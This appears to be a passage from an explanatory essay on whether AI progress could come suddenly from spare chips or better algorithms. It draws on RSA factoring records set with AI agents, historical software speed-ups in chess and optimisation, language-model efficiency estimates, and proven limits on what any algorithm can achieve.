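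The handicap might not last long, though. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that AI prices were falling 13-fold a year. At that rate a hundredfold excess would disappear in less than two years, although some of the fall may reflect cheaper chips or lower profit margins rather than better software. The overhang would then develop over many months, which is still fast but would give rivals and governments time to notice.

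Even 200,000 researchers would be a big change for AI research, because the leading companies together employ only about 10,000 people, many of whom aren't researchers. In the whole economy, seven million digital workers would add less than 1% to the workforce. Progress could therefore jump in one field without jumping everywhere, at least until the AIs had used it to improve themselves or pay for more chips. More chips are coming anyway. By October 2026, Epoch AI thought that data-centre construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

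### Are the chips really spare?

Most AI chips are already in use, although the word "overhang" suggests idle machines. Epoch AI noted in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. OpenAI's inference chips were answering about four billion ChatGPT messages a day by late 2025, and the estimate of 20 million researchers assumes that those chips stop answering messages.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because chips being busy prevents sudden progress only if their present work is worth more than the work that would replace it. At $10 per million tokens, a typical price for GPT-5's output, the 500,000 tokens needed for a day of expert research would cost $5. A company whose AI could do that would move chips to research from almost any other job. It could also keep serving its customers, since a tenth of the chips would be enough to run two million AI researchers.

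A small project that owns no chips is in a worse position. It has to rent them in a market where they are already scarce, and the rent will rise as soon as anyone else has similar software. It could justify paying much more, since $500 for a day of expert research may still be a bargain, but it would need the money before it had produced much. An overhang of busy chips therefore favours whoever already owns many of them, unless the newcomer steals computing time or needs little of it.

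The AI researchers would also need chips for their experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them for inference. If 20 million researchers shared the remaining 616,000, there would be about 32 researchers per chip. They could do a lot of mathematics and programming, but not many large training runs.

Difficult work also takes longer than the benchmark suggests. A project lasting several months may not be just a series of eight-hour runs. An AI on a long job has to keep track of more and more material. This can make memory, rather than arithmetic, the limit on how fast its chips work, so each chip supports fewer instances. Adding researchers can't speed up some steps. Chan and colleagues point out, for example, that a single training run can take three months or more.

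Finally, the copies are alike. Suppose one attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them succeed with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

But if the model fails because it lacks some necessary idea, all 100 instances are likely to fail for the same reason, and a million would do little better. Their similarity also helps, because developers can give every instance what one of them has learned, which no company can do with its employees. Even so, Phil Trammell argues in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* that progress may depend on how well millions of virtual researchers can divide up their work and combine the results.

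The figure of 20 million is best read as an upper limit on how much the hardware could help if the work suited it, because an instance that repeats another's mistake uses as many tokens as one that makes a discovery.

### An overhang in factoring

Two records set in September 2026 are a small example of AI finding a use for idle machines. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, relies on the difficulty of working out which two prime numbers were multiplied to make a much larger number. According to Scientific American, the company RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a challenge in 1991. The public record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, which has 260 digits, or 862 bits. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, of Anthropic, factored the 896-bit RSA-896. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, so anyone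 can check the result by multiplying them.

Both used a known algorithm, the general number field sieve. Its central trick also works on small numbers such as 91. Dividing 10² by 91 leaves 9, which is 3². So 91 divides 10² − 3², which equals (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), and the two brackets give its factors, 7 and 13. With a 260-digit number, nobody can find a suitable pair of squares directly, so the program first collects billions of partial results, called relations, in a stage called sieving. It then solves a very large system of equations to find a combination of relations that produces a pair of squares.

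Lu's contribution was engineering. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo's summary of Lu's technical account, reports that he used AI agents called Devin to help him move the open-source program CADO-NFS onto GPUs and tune it. This made sieving about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known method. The job took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth some $414,000. Sieving took 3,813 of those GPU-days, and the system of equations took 467. Lu finished the main computation in about two weeks, so he must have averaged around 350 GPUs.

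Weis adapted existing software with Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that he needed ten days and about 30 GPU-years to factor RSA-896, which is equivalent to 1,100 GPUs running throughout. By the standard formula for the sieve's running time, RSA-896 takes about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260. Weis used about 2.2 times as many GPU-days as the RSA-260 record, so if the chips were similar, most of the saving had come with that first record. That would fit an overhang, which should produce a one-off jump followed by ordinary growth.

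*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that both computations used idle GPUs. The machines and the algorithm had existed for years, but nobody had written a fast program to run the algorithm on those machines, probably because few skilled programmers had a reason to spend months on it. AI agents greatly reduced the labour required. The same may be true of many other tasks for which the right software is known in principle and is only tedious to write.

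However, sieving is unusually well suited to spare hardware, because each machine can search for relations alone, and if one stops, the others carry on. *Recycling the World Computer*, a presentation by Cowen, Mancuso and Mobin about the cloud company Modal, explains that a large fleet of GPUs will always have some idle capacity, and that the best use for it is work like this, with many parallel parts that hardly communicate. AI research has fewer such parts. Factoring a number also doesn't help anyone build a better factoring program, so there was no feedback to turn the jump into an explosion.

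The overhang also did not bring RSA-2048, the key size in common use, within reach. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a monitoring site, estimates that breaking it would take 35 billion times as much work as breaking RSA-896. With the same software, all the world's AI chips working together perfectly would need about 24,000 years. But Weis thinks that many organisations with large numbers of GPUs could now break the smaller 1024-bit keys that some older systems still use. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November, DeepMind's agents and a group of cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor such keys and another to forge signatures made with them.

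## How much hardware has better software replaced?

Lu cut the computation needed for sieving to about a tenth without using a new algorithm. Over longer periods, and with new algorithms, software gains have ranged from no larger than this to thousands of times larger. The clearest measurements come from older fields such as chess and industrial planning, because anyone can still run the old programs and time them.

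### A chess champion on a 1994 PC

In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Its algorithms were simple by today's standards, and most of its strength came from hardware: 30 processors running at 120 MHz, plus 480 chips built only to play chess. In August 2020 a writer using the name hippke published *Measuring hardware overhang*, which tried to find out how little hardware a modern program would need to play as well as Kasparov.

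The program was Stockfish 8, one of the strongest engines of the classical kind, which search through possible moves without a large neural network. To simulate slower processors, hippke limited the number of positions that Stockfish could examine in a game. Stockfish then played about ten thousand simulated matches against older engines and slowed-down copies of itself, which gave a rating for each speed. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much. Finally, hippke used old benchmarks to match each speed to a real processor, with an error of perhaps 20% in the speed and up to two years in the date.

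The chess engine Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 on a 2019 computer. Its rating fell to 2,850, Kasparov's level, when it was limited to 68 million instructions per second. Intel's 100 MHz 486 chip, which went on sale in 1994, could run 70 million per second, so with the right software an ordinary desktop computer could have beaten the champion three years before a supercomputer did. Overall, hippke estimated that better chess algorithms were worth two to three orders of magnitude in compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

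The experiment somewhat overstated how well Stockfish would run on a 486. Stockfish had a gigabyte of memory at every speed, and hippke conceded in the comments on *Measuring hardware overhang* that machines of that age almost never had that much. Modern software also had a smaller advantage on the still older 386, since no algorithm can do much on a very slow computer. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that does use a large neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000, and its larger networks might not run on an old machine at all.

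Some of the progress may therefore consist of learning to use bigger computers. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes a way to find out. The first step is to run Fritz, the 1995 computer chess champion, and a recent Stockfish, each on the hardware it used in competition. The second is to test whichever modern engine plays best on the 1995 hardware. If that engine beats Fritz easily, programmers in 1995 were missing good ideas that they could have used at once. If it barely wins, the ideas they were missing would have been of little use to them.

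### Eighty-two years or one minute

A more famous example comes from linear programming, a method for finding the best plan, such as the cheapest production schedule, when all the costs and limits are proportional to the quantities. Martin Grötschel, an optimisation expert, observed that one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute by 2003. This was about 43 million times faster. Faster computers contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

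Slides from the software company Gurobi (2017) show where the figure for algorithms comes from. The test ran three versions of the same commercial program, CPLEX, on one 2 GHz Pentium 4 computer, using a problem with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds. Since the computer was the same each time, the whole 43,500-fold speed-up came from software. An earlier edition of the slides, Gurobi (2015), records that the 1988 version was still running after 23 days. The figure of roughly 82 years is an estimate of how long that version would have taken on a 1988 computer, which was about a thousand times slower.

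The original passage introduces the result as "just one example" (as noted in an answer to *Does progress in algorithms beat progress in hardware*), but people often repeat it as evidence that algorithms improve faster than hardware in general.

### Were the famous cases typical?

Examples based on a single problem probably overstate typical progress, because someone who wants to illustrate progress will naturally choose a problem that has seen a lot of it, and a new method can happen to suit one problem perfectly. A fairer test averages results over many problems.

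*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch et al., 2022) compares hardware and software gains in linear programming and in the harder problem of mixed-integer programming, where some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of factories to build. Over the two decades, computers became about 20 times faster at this work, while algorithms improved ninefold for linear programming and about 50-fold for mixed-integer programming.

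A ninefold gain in twenty years is far smaller than a 43,500-fold gain in fifteen. Part of the difference may be that there were more large ideas left to find in the earlier period. But Koch and colleagues also found that gains varied enormously from problem to problem, so averages in the tens can easily include a few gains in the thousands.

The averages are also biased, but in the opposite direction. Modern programs solve many problems in seconds that the old ones can't solve in any reasonable time. Nobody can calculate a speed-up when the old program never finishes, so the averages leave out the largest gains. Koch and colleagues therefore think their numbers considerably underestimate algorithmic progress. The famous planning problem would also have been left out if nobody had been willing to run a computer for a month.

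Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, avoided some of these difficulties by comparing 20-year-old SAT solvers on new computers with modern solvers on 20-year-old computers. A SAT solver looks for a way to make a long logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. They concluded that two decades of better algorithms had at least as much effect as two decades of better hardware.

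Over twenty years, a typical field with active researchers seems to gain about as much from software as from hardware, sometimes several times more, and in exceptional cases thousands of times more. But whole fields made these gains over long periods, and no single group had all of them while its rivals had none.

### How to measure efficiency when nobody reruns the old program

Language models are harder to compare because training them is expensive. Retraining a large model with the methods of five years ago would occupy a data centre for months and produce a model that nobody would use. Researchers therefore mostly work from records of models that companies have already trained. They need to know how capable each model is and how much compute was used to train it.

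Capability is the harder of the two to measure. If a benchmark is too hard, bad and terrible models both score 0%, and if it is too easy, all the good ones score close to 100%. Models outgrow most benchmarks within a few years, so a model from 2021 and one from 2026 may have no informative test in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by placing models, rated by capability, and benchmarks, rated by difficulty, on a single scale. Suppose model X scores 90% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one, while model Y has taken only the hard test and scored 60%. Y is probably the stronger model and would probably score above 90% on the easy test. With enough overlaps of this kind, a computer can work out the positions of models that never took the same test.

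The next step is to separate the effect of better software from the effect of more compute. In its simplest form, the calculation fits an equation such as

score = a + b × log₁₀(C) + g × t,

where C is training compute and t is the year. The number b is how many points a model gains from ten times as much compute, and g is how many points models gain in a year if their compute stays the same. A year of better software is then worth as much as multiplying the compute by 10^(g/b). With invented values of 20 points for b and 15.6 for g, that is 10^0.78, or about six.

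Epoch AI also found a figure of roughly six for frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. The estimate depends on the equation correctly separating the effects of software and compute. This is difficult because almost every new frontier model has had both newer software and more compute than the last. If the fit is slightly off, some of the progress that came from hardware will be counted as software progress, or the reverse.

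Training compute also leaves out inference, the computing a model does to produce answers once it is trained. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best capability score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time companies turned to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. These models get more from the same training run but use more compute for each answer. Some of the hardware that software appears to have replaced in training may now be needed for inference instead.

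### Three times a year, or six, or sixty?

In an earlier, much-cited study of hundreds of language models, published in 2024, Ho and other colleagues estimated that the training compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or between 2.5-fold and threefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's later argument that new software and large computers tended to arrive together in the data, and that correcting for this might reduce the total gain about tenfold. Efficiency would then have only doubled each year.

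The newer figure of sixfold may be consistent with the older estimate. It covers a later period, when capability was rising faster, and it measures performance on useful tasks. The older estimate measured how well models predict text, so it could not have included gains from reinforcement learning.

*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post from December 2025, puts the rate far higher, at between 16-fold and 60-fold. It takes an existing model and estimates how much compute later developers needed to match it. In the comments, a reader objected that the result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people believe that their developers used a huge amount of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Starting from a wasteful model exaggerates the progress made by the next developer to match it. The reader expected that without these two models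 the method would give about the same answer as earlier work.

An example with invented numbers shows how both sides could be right. In January 2025 a company uses poor methods to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, when the best methods of the time would have needed only 2 × 10²⁵. Over the next year the best methods become six times as efficient, and in January 2026 a rival that uses them matches the model with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The compute needed to catch up has fallen 30-fold, although the best methods have improved only sixfold. The remaining factor of five comes from avoiding the first company's waste, a gain the field can make only once.

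Catching up would probably be quicker than pushing the frontier even if nobody wasted anything. A follower knows that the goal is possible, can read about some of the methods, and may be able to train its model on the leader's answers. The frontier rate is therefore the better guide to how fast the best algorithms improve. The catch-up rate better shows how fast the computing power needed for an existing capability falls, and this affects how long a head start lasts.

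Converted to annual rates, the language-model figures are high by the standards of older software. (The row for image recognition comes from a 2020 estimate by Hernandez and Brown of the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known program from 2012.)

| Software | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planning problem | 1988–2003 | 43,500× | 2.0× |
| Linear programming, average | 2001–2020 | 9× | 1.1× |
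| Mixed-integer programming, average | 2001–2020 | 50× | 1.2× |
| Image recognition | 2012–2019 | 44× | 1.7× |
| Language models, text prediction | 2012–2023 | 22,000× | 2.5× to 3× |
| Language models, frontier capability | 2025 estimate | | about 6× |
| Language models, catching up | 2025 estimate | | 16× to 60× |

### Frontier models from modest training runs

Outsiders usually have to guess how much compute a company used, and errors in those guesses lead to errors in their estimates of efficiency. In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that many of the guesses about its models had been too high. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in the world, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities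 in recent years.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4, and they are far more capable. If efficiency rose sixfold a year for those three years, software contributed a factor of 216 and bigger training runs a factor of less than five. The comparison is between models from two companies and the sixfold rate is an estimate, but even at threefold a year the software factor would be 27.

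backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the limit of 10²⁶ includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so Anthropic was not hiding a large second stage. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the word "most" still allows the largest models, such as Fable 5, to have used more. He guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5, and thought that methods found since then were worth about a factor of three. If so, a developer with the newest methods could now match Fable 5 with 10²⁶.

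A run of 10²⁶ FLOP doesn't need an enormous data centre. At 40% of their peak speed, 25,000 H100s, less than 0.1% of the world's AI chips, would finish it in about four months. This fits quite well with a small project being at the frontier. It also makes such a project harder to notice, because laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for a frontier model.

But the final run uses only part of the compute needed to develop a frontier model. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the post, explains that companies also need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, as long as its research keeps becoming more productive.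 Anthropic, however, was spending billions of dollars a quarter on compute while it found its efficient methods. A project with 25,000 chips could probably have used those methods if it had been given them, but it's much less clear that it could have discovered them.

Kaplan also published figures showing the same mismatch between pretraining loss (errors in predicting text) and capability as with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which date from June 2024 to February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. By contrast, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, according to the evaluation group METR, OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in capability. An estimate of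 software progress based on loss would therefore have been too low in 2024 and might be too high in 2026.

Anthropic's loss has fallen quickly in 2026 as well, from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its most capable released model. An unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.225 and a capability score of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan didn't say how much compute went into the unreleased model, so outsiders can't tell how much of that improvement came from software.

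### Improvements that need a large computer

Gundlach and colleagues found in tests that a small machine with 2023 software could do the work of fewer than 100 such machines with 2012 software. The figure of 22,000 for the years up to 2023 therefore does not apply at small scale.

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one improvement from a modern system and measure how much more compute it then needs to do equally well. They tested several standard parts of a small Transformer, such as the optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting the model's parameters during training. Most of these parts reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two each. The improvements also overlapped, so combining them saved less compute than multiplying their separate gains would suggest. Including the step from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, the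 predicted total was a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was only 7.9. They estimated from other research that improvements they hadn't tested would add less than another factor of ten.

This left a factor of more than 200 to explain, and their explanation is that some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their benefit grows with the amount of compute. The mathematics is fairly simple. As compute C increases, a model's loss usually falls along a curve of the form

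loss = L₀ + k × C^(−α),

where L₀ is the part that no amount of training can remove. The exponent α describes how quickly extra compute pays off. Suppose the old algorithm has exponent a and the new one has exponent b. They reach the same loss when

k₁ × C₁^(−a) = k₂ × C₂^(−b),

and solving this for the ratio of old compute to new gives

C₁ / C₂ = constant × C₁^(1 − a/b).

If the exponents are equal, the power is zero and the new algorithm is better by the same factor at every scale. If b is larger than a, the advantage grows with scale. For example, if a/b were 0.8 (an invented value), a thousand times more compute would make the advantage about four times as large (1,000^0.2).

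Gundlach and colleagues trained models of different sizes and found that the Transformer had a clearly larger exponent than the LSTM, so its advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within their experiments. A modern Transformer and a 2017-style one had almost the same exponent, which means the many small improvements made in between had made the Transformer better by a roughly constant factor.

The other scale-dependent gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that size and text should grow equally, so that a hundred times more compute means a model ten times as large and ten times as much text. The two rules give similar results within the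 range that the 2020 experiments covered, and the difference matters only well above it. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in those experiments, so a project that can run only small models could make a similar mistake.

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 levels of compute. The move from the LSTM to the Transformer provided a factor of 352, and the new rule for dividing compute another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, these two changes make up 88% of the total. Better data and better ways of cutting text into tokens could explain much of the remaining gap to 22,000. The researchers left these out because they considered the published estimates, up to 3 for data and 1.68 for tokens, too uncertain. Including both would bring the total to about 17,000.

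Data may matter even more than that. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public recipe for building models and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 at full speed could perform in about three hours, six years of better data were worth a factor of 12.0 and six years of better recipes a factor of 3.7. Even if the two gains multiply fully, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. That is far below sixfold a year, as one would expect if much frontier progress needs large computers. However, the experiment covered only pretraining and used fairly easy tests, so it would have missed any gains from reinforcement learning. Since the recipes and data were all public, a small project could have had the whole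 44-fold gain, but so could all its rivals.

The case for scale dependence relies on extrapolating from small models. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, and a small error in an exponent becomes a large one when the curve is extended that far. Some earlier studies also found that changing a model's design made little difference to its exponent. However, a study of speech recognition found the same advantage for Transformers over LSTMs, and the 77-fold estimate at 2017 levels of compute is close to the 60-fold estimate that Ho's 2024 work reached for the same change using a different method.

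If most of the gains do depend on scale, the usual practice of quoting them as a rate per year is misleading. The compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so much of what looked like a steady supply of new ideas may have been a few old ideas becoming more valuable as compute grew. Davidson suggests a correction, using an invented example in which a company found a gain of a little over threefold by comparing its 2025 methods with a 2026 model trained on three times as much compute. To remove the effect of the extra compute, the company would use its new methods to train a model at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the real gain is 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks the correction is usually about this small when companies measure their progress every year, though it matters for predicting whether AI could keep improving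 on fixed hardware.

This matters much more for a small project, since its rivals may have a thousand times as much compute, not three times. The algorithm that Byrnes expects, which could run on a gaming GPU, is possible, but it would break with the past decade of language-model research, in which the biggest known improvements have most helped the people with the biggest computers.

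## What mathematical limits does every algorithm face?

Language models have needed less and less compute for the same result, but this can't go on forever. For some tasks, mathematicians have proved a minimum number of steps that any algorithm must take. Neither a leader nor a pool can go below that minimum, though a pool with more machines may get through the steps faster. A lead in algorithms therefore helps most on tasks where everyone is still far from the minimum, and that distance varies enormously from task to task.

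### Sorting and blind search

Sorting a list shows how much work a better algorithm can save. A simple method scans the whole list for the smallest item, scans it again for the next smallest, and so on. For a million items, that takes about 10¹² comparisons. Merge sort instead splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the two by repeatedly comparing their front items and taking the smaller. Each round of merging needs at most one comparison per item, and 20 rounds are enough because 2²⁰ is about a million. The total is about 2 × 10⁷ comparisons, 50,000 times fewer than the simple method needs.

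Suppose every machine makes a billion comparisons a second. A leader running merge sort on one machine finishes in 0.02 seconds. Even if the work is divided perfectly, a pool of 40 machines using the simple method takes 25 seconds, and a pool of 500 takes two.

Once everyone has merge sort, there is almost nothing left to gain. A list of n items can start in any of n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and sorting it means finding out which one. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. Therefore

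2ᵏ ≥ n!, or k ≥ log₂(n!).

Three items can be in six possible orders, but two comparisons have only four possible results, so two comparisons can't always sort them. Sorting a million items by comparisons takes at least about 1.85 × 10⁷ comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort never needs more than 1.90 × 10⁷, so a perfect method would reduce that maximum by less than 3%.

This minimum applies only to methods that compare items with each other. Radix sort can take fewer steps because it puts numbers into bins by their digits instead of comparing them. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists this kind of specialisation as one of many ways around a mathematical limit. But radix sort still has to read every item at least once, so it can't beat merge sort by much more than a factor of 20 on a million items.

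Blind search is the opposite case. Suppose one of N boxes contains a prize and nothing on the outside shows which. Opening a wrong box rules out only that box, so the chance of having found the prize after k tries is k/N, whatever order the searcher chooses. The average search takes about N/2 tries, and no classical algorithm can do better. A pool with 1,000 times the hardware finishes 1,000 times faster. With 10¹⁵ boxes, a machine making a billion tries a second needs about six days on average, while a thousand such machines need about eight minutes.

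A quantum computer running Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm would need only about (π/4)√N steps, which is 25 million for 10¹⁵ boxes instead of 500 trillion. If it took a thousand steps a second (an invented figure), it would finish in seven hours, well before a single ordinary machine but long after the pool. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum algorithm can improve on the square root, so a project could make this gain only once. Splitting the search among a thousand quantum computers would make it only about 32 times as fast.

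### Why "no free lunch" doesn't make all algorithms equal

A theorem about search can seem to imply that no algorithm is really better than another. David Wolpert and William Macready published it in 1997 under the name "no free lunch". Suppose an algorithm tries candidates from a finite set X, never the same one twice, and learns the score of each. The scores come from a finite set Y, and a function f assigns them to the candidates. Then for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any number of tries m and any sequence of scores d,

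Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂),

where both sums run over every possible function from X to Y. In words, if all possible problems count equally, both algorithms are equally likely to see any given sequence of scores, so neither finds good candidates sooner on average.

An example with three boxes shows why. Each box either contains a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Anyone who opens two boxes will find at least one prize in six of the eight. This is true whichever two they open, even if they choose the second after looking in the first.

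The theorem doesn't limit AI much in practice because nearly all of the functions in that sum are as patternless as a series of coin tosses. With 1,000 candidates and scores of 0 or 1, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible functions but fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ programs shorter than 900 bits, so fewer than one function in 2¹⁰⁰ has a description more than 10% shorter than the full list of its scores. Real problems have far more structure. Swapping two neighbouring stops on a delivery route usually changes its length only slightly, whereas in a typical function from the theorem the new length would be unrelated to the old one. An algorithm that assumes similar routes have similar lengths does better on real routes and correspondingly worse on patternless problems, which delivery companies don't face.

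### Hard problems and good-enough answers

Most interesting tasks lie between sorting and blind search, because they have structure that nobody knows how to exploit fully. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

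The standard example is 3-SAT, the version of the SAT problem in which each condition involves three variables. A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible assignments of true and false. Trying them all at a billion a second would take 40 trillion years. The best practical algorithms are guaranteed to finish in around 1.31ⁿ steps for n variables. For 100 variables, that is less than 10¹² steps, which would take under 20 minutes at the same speed. 3-SAT is still intractable in theory with either method, despite the vast difference in speed, because the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of variables.

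Extra hardware helps little with problems like this. If a pool has 40 times as many machines as the leader and both try every assignment, the pool can handle only about five more variables in the same time, because 2⁵ is 32. With the 1.31ⁿ method, it can handle about 14 more. Exponential difficulty therefore reduces the advantage of having more chips, measured by the size of problem each side can solve.

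A nearly optimal solution is often good enough. Suppose a manager wants to split the staff into two teams that separate as many pairs of quarrelling colleagues as possible. This is the Max-Cut problem, and it is NP-hard. Assigning people at random separates half the pairs on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a polynomial-time method that achieves, on average, at least 0.878 of the best possible result. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) recounts that for a long time researchers could prove only that it was NP-hard to guarantee more than 16/17, or about 0.941. Nobody knew whether a better polynomial-time method could reach a figure in between.

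OpenAI closed that gap in October 2026, when it released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. A unique game is a network in which every point needs one of R labels, and every link has a rule that matches the labels one to one (*Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) gives a formal definition). The label at one end of a link therefore determines the label at the other. If some labelling satisfies every rule, an algorithm can easily find it by picking a label for one point, following the links, and starting again with a different label if it reaches a contradiction.

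The problem becomes hard if even a few rules have to fail. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, states the theorem exactly. For any fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, there is a number of labels for which it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some labelling satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules from networks where no labelling satisfies more than a fraction δ. If ε and δ are both 0.01, no fast algorithm can reliably tell a network where at least 99% of the rules can be satisfied together from one where at most 1% can, unless P = NP.

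Researchers had already shown what would follow for other problems. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that for a series of optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, the technique behind the 0.878 method. OpenAI also released direct proofs for several of these. For Max-Cut, it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed fraction above the Goemans–Williamson figure. Vertex Cover asks for the smallest group of people that includes at least one person from every quarrel. A simple method finds a group at most twice as large as necessary, and guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard. Previously, this had been proved only for factors below about 1.41.

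These limits apply to a leader and its rivals alike. If the best possible division separates 1,000 pairs, anyone using the 1995 method can expect to separate at least 878, and unless P = NP, nobody will ever have a fast method that guarantees 89% on every problem. The guarantee also limits the possible gain from a better algorithm. Even a perfect solver would beat the 1995 method by at most about 14%, since 1,000 / 878 is about 1.14.

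Other problems leave much more room for a better method to improve results. Fortnow lists some for which no fast method can guarantee a result within any constant factor of the best. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, mentions a stronger result for the closest vector problem, which asks for the point of a regular grid nearest to a given target. This problem is hard to approximate even within a factor that grows as a power of the problem's size. On such problems, a project whose method works well on the cases it meets could have a very large advantage over rivals without such a method.

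### Supposed limits that AI overturned

The minimum for sorting has been proved, but many other limits are only hypotheses, which researchers adopted because decades of work had failed to produce a faster algorithm. AI refuted several of these hypotheses in October 2026.

One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook algorithm takes about n² steps. Researchers had managed to speed it up only slightly, and many came to assume that the exponent of 2 was the lowest possible. Then Claude found an algorithm that takes n^1.9992 steps, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, simplified and strengthened. The gain is

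n² / n^1.9992 = n^0.0008,

which for a billion numbers is about 1.017. The new algorithm would therefore be less than 2% faster, ignoring constants, the fixed costs per step that exponents leave out. In practice they would probably make it slower. At a billion steps a second, the textbook method would take one machine 32 years and the lower exponent would save about six months. A pool of 40 machines using the textbook method could finish in under ten months. The new algorithm would be twice as fast only for a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, and the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

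The discovery is still interesting because Claude made it by adapting a method that had been in print since 1982. Researchers had known since about 2010 how to turn 3SUM into a problem about triangles in a network. They also knew how to solve that problem by calculating scattered entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. The obvious choices were to calculate each entry separately or to calculate the entire product. Claude started with the 1982 method, which calculates the entire product, and left out operations that contributed only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed.

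The same algorithm also sped up many other problems, including finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, where the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995. That breadth makes it an insight in Yudkowsky's sense, but the speedup was so small that a project that had kept it secret would have gained almost nothing over its rivals.

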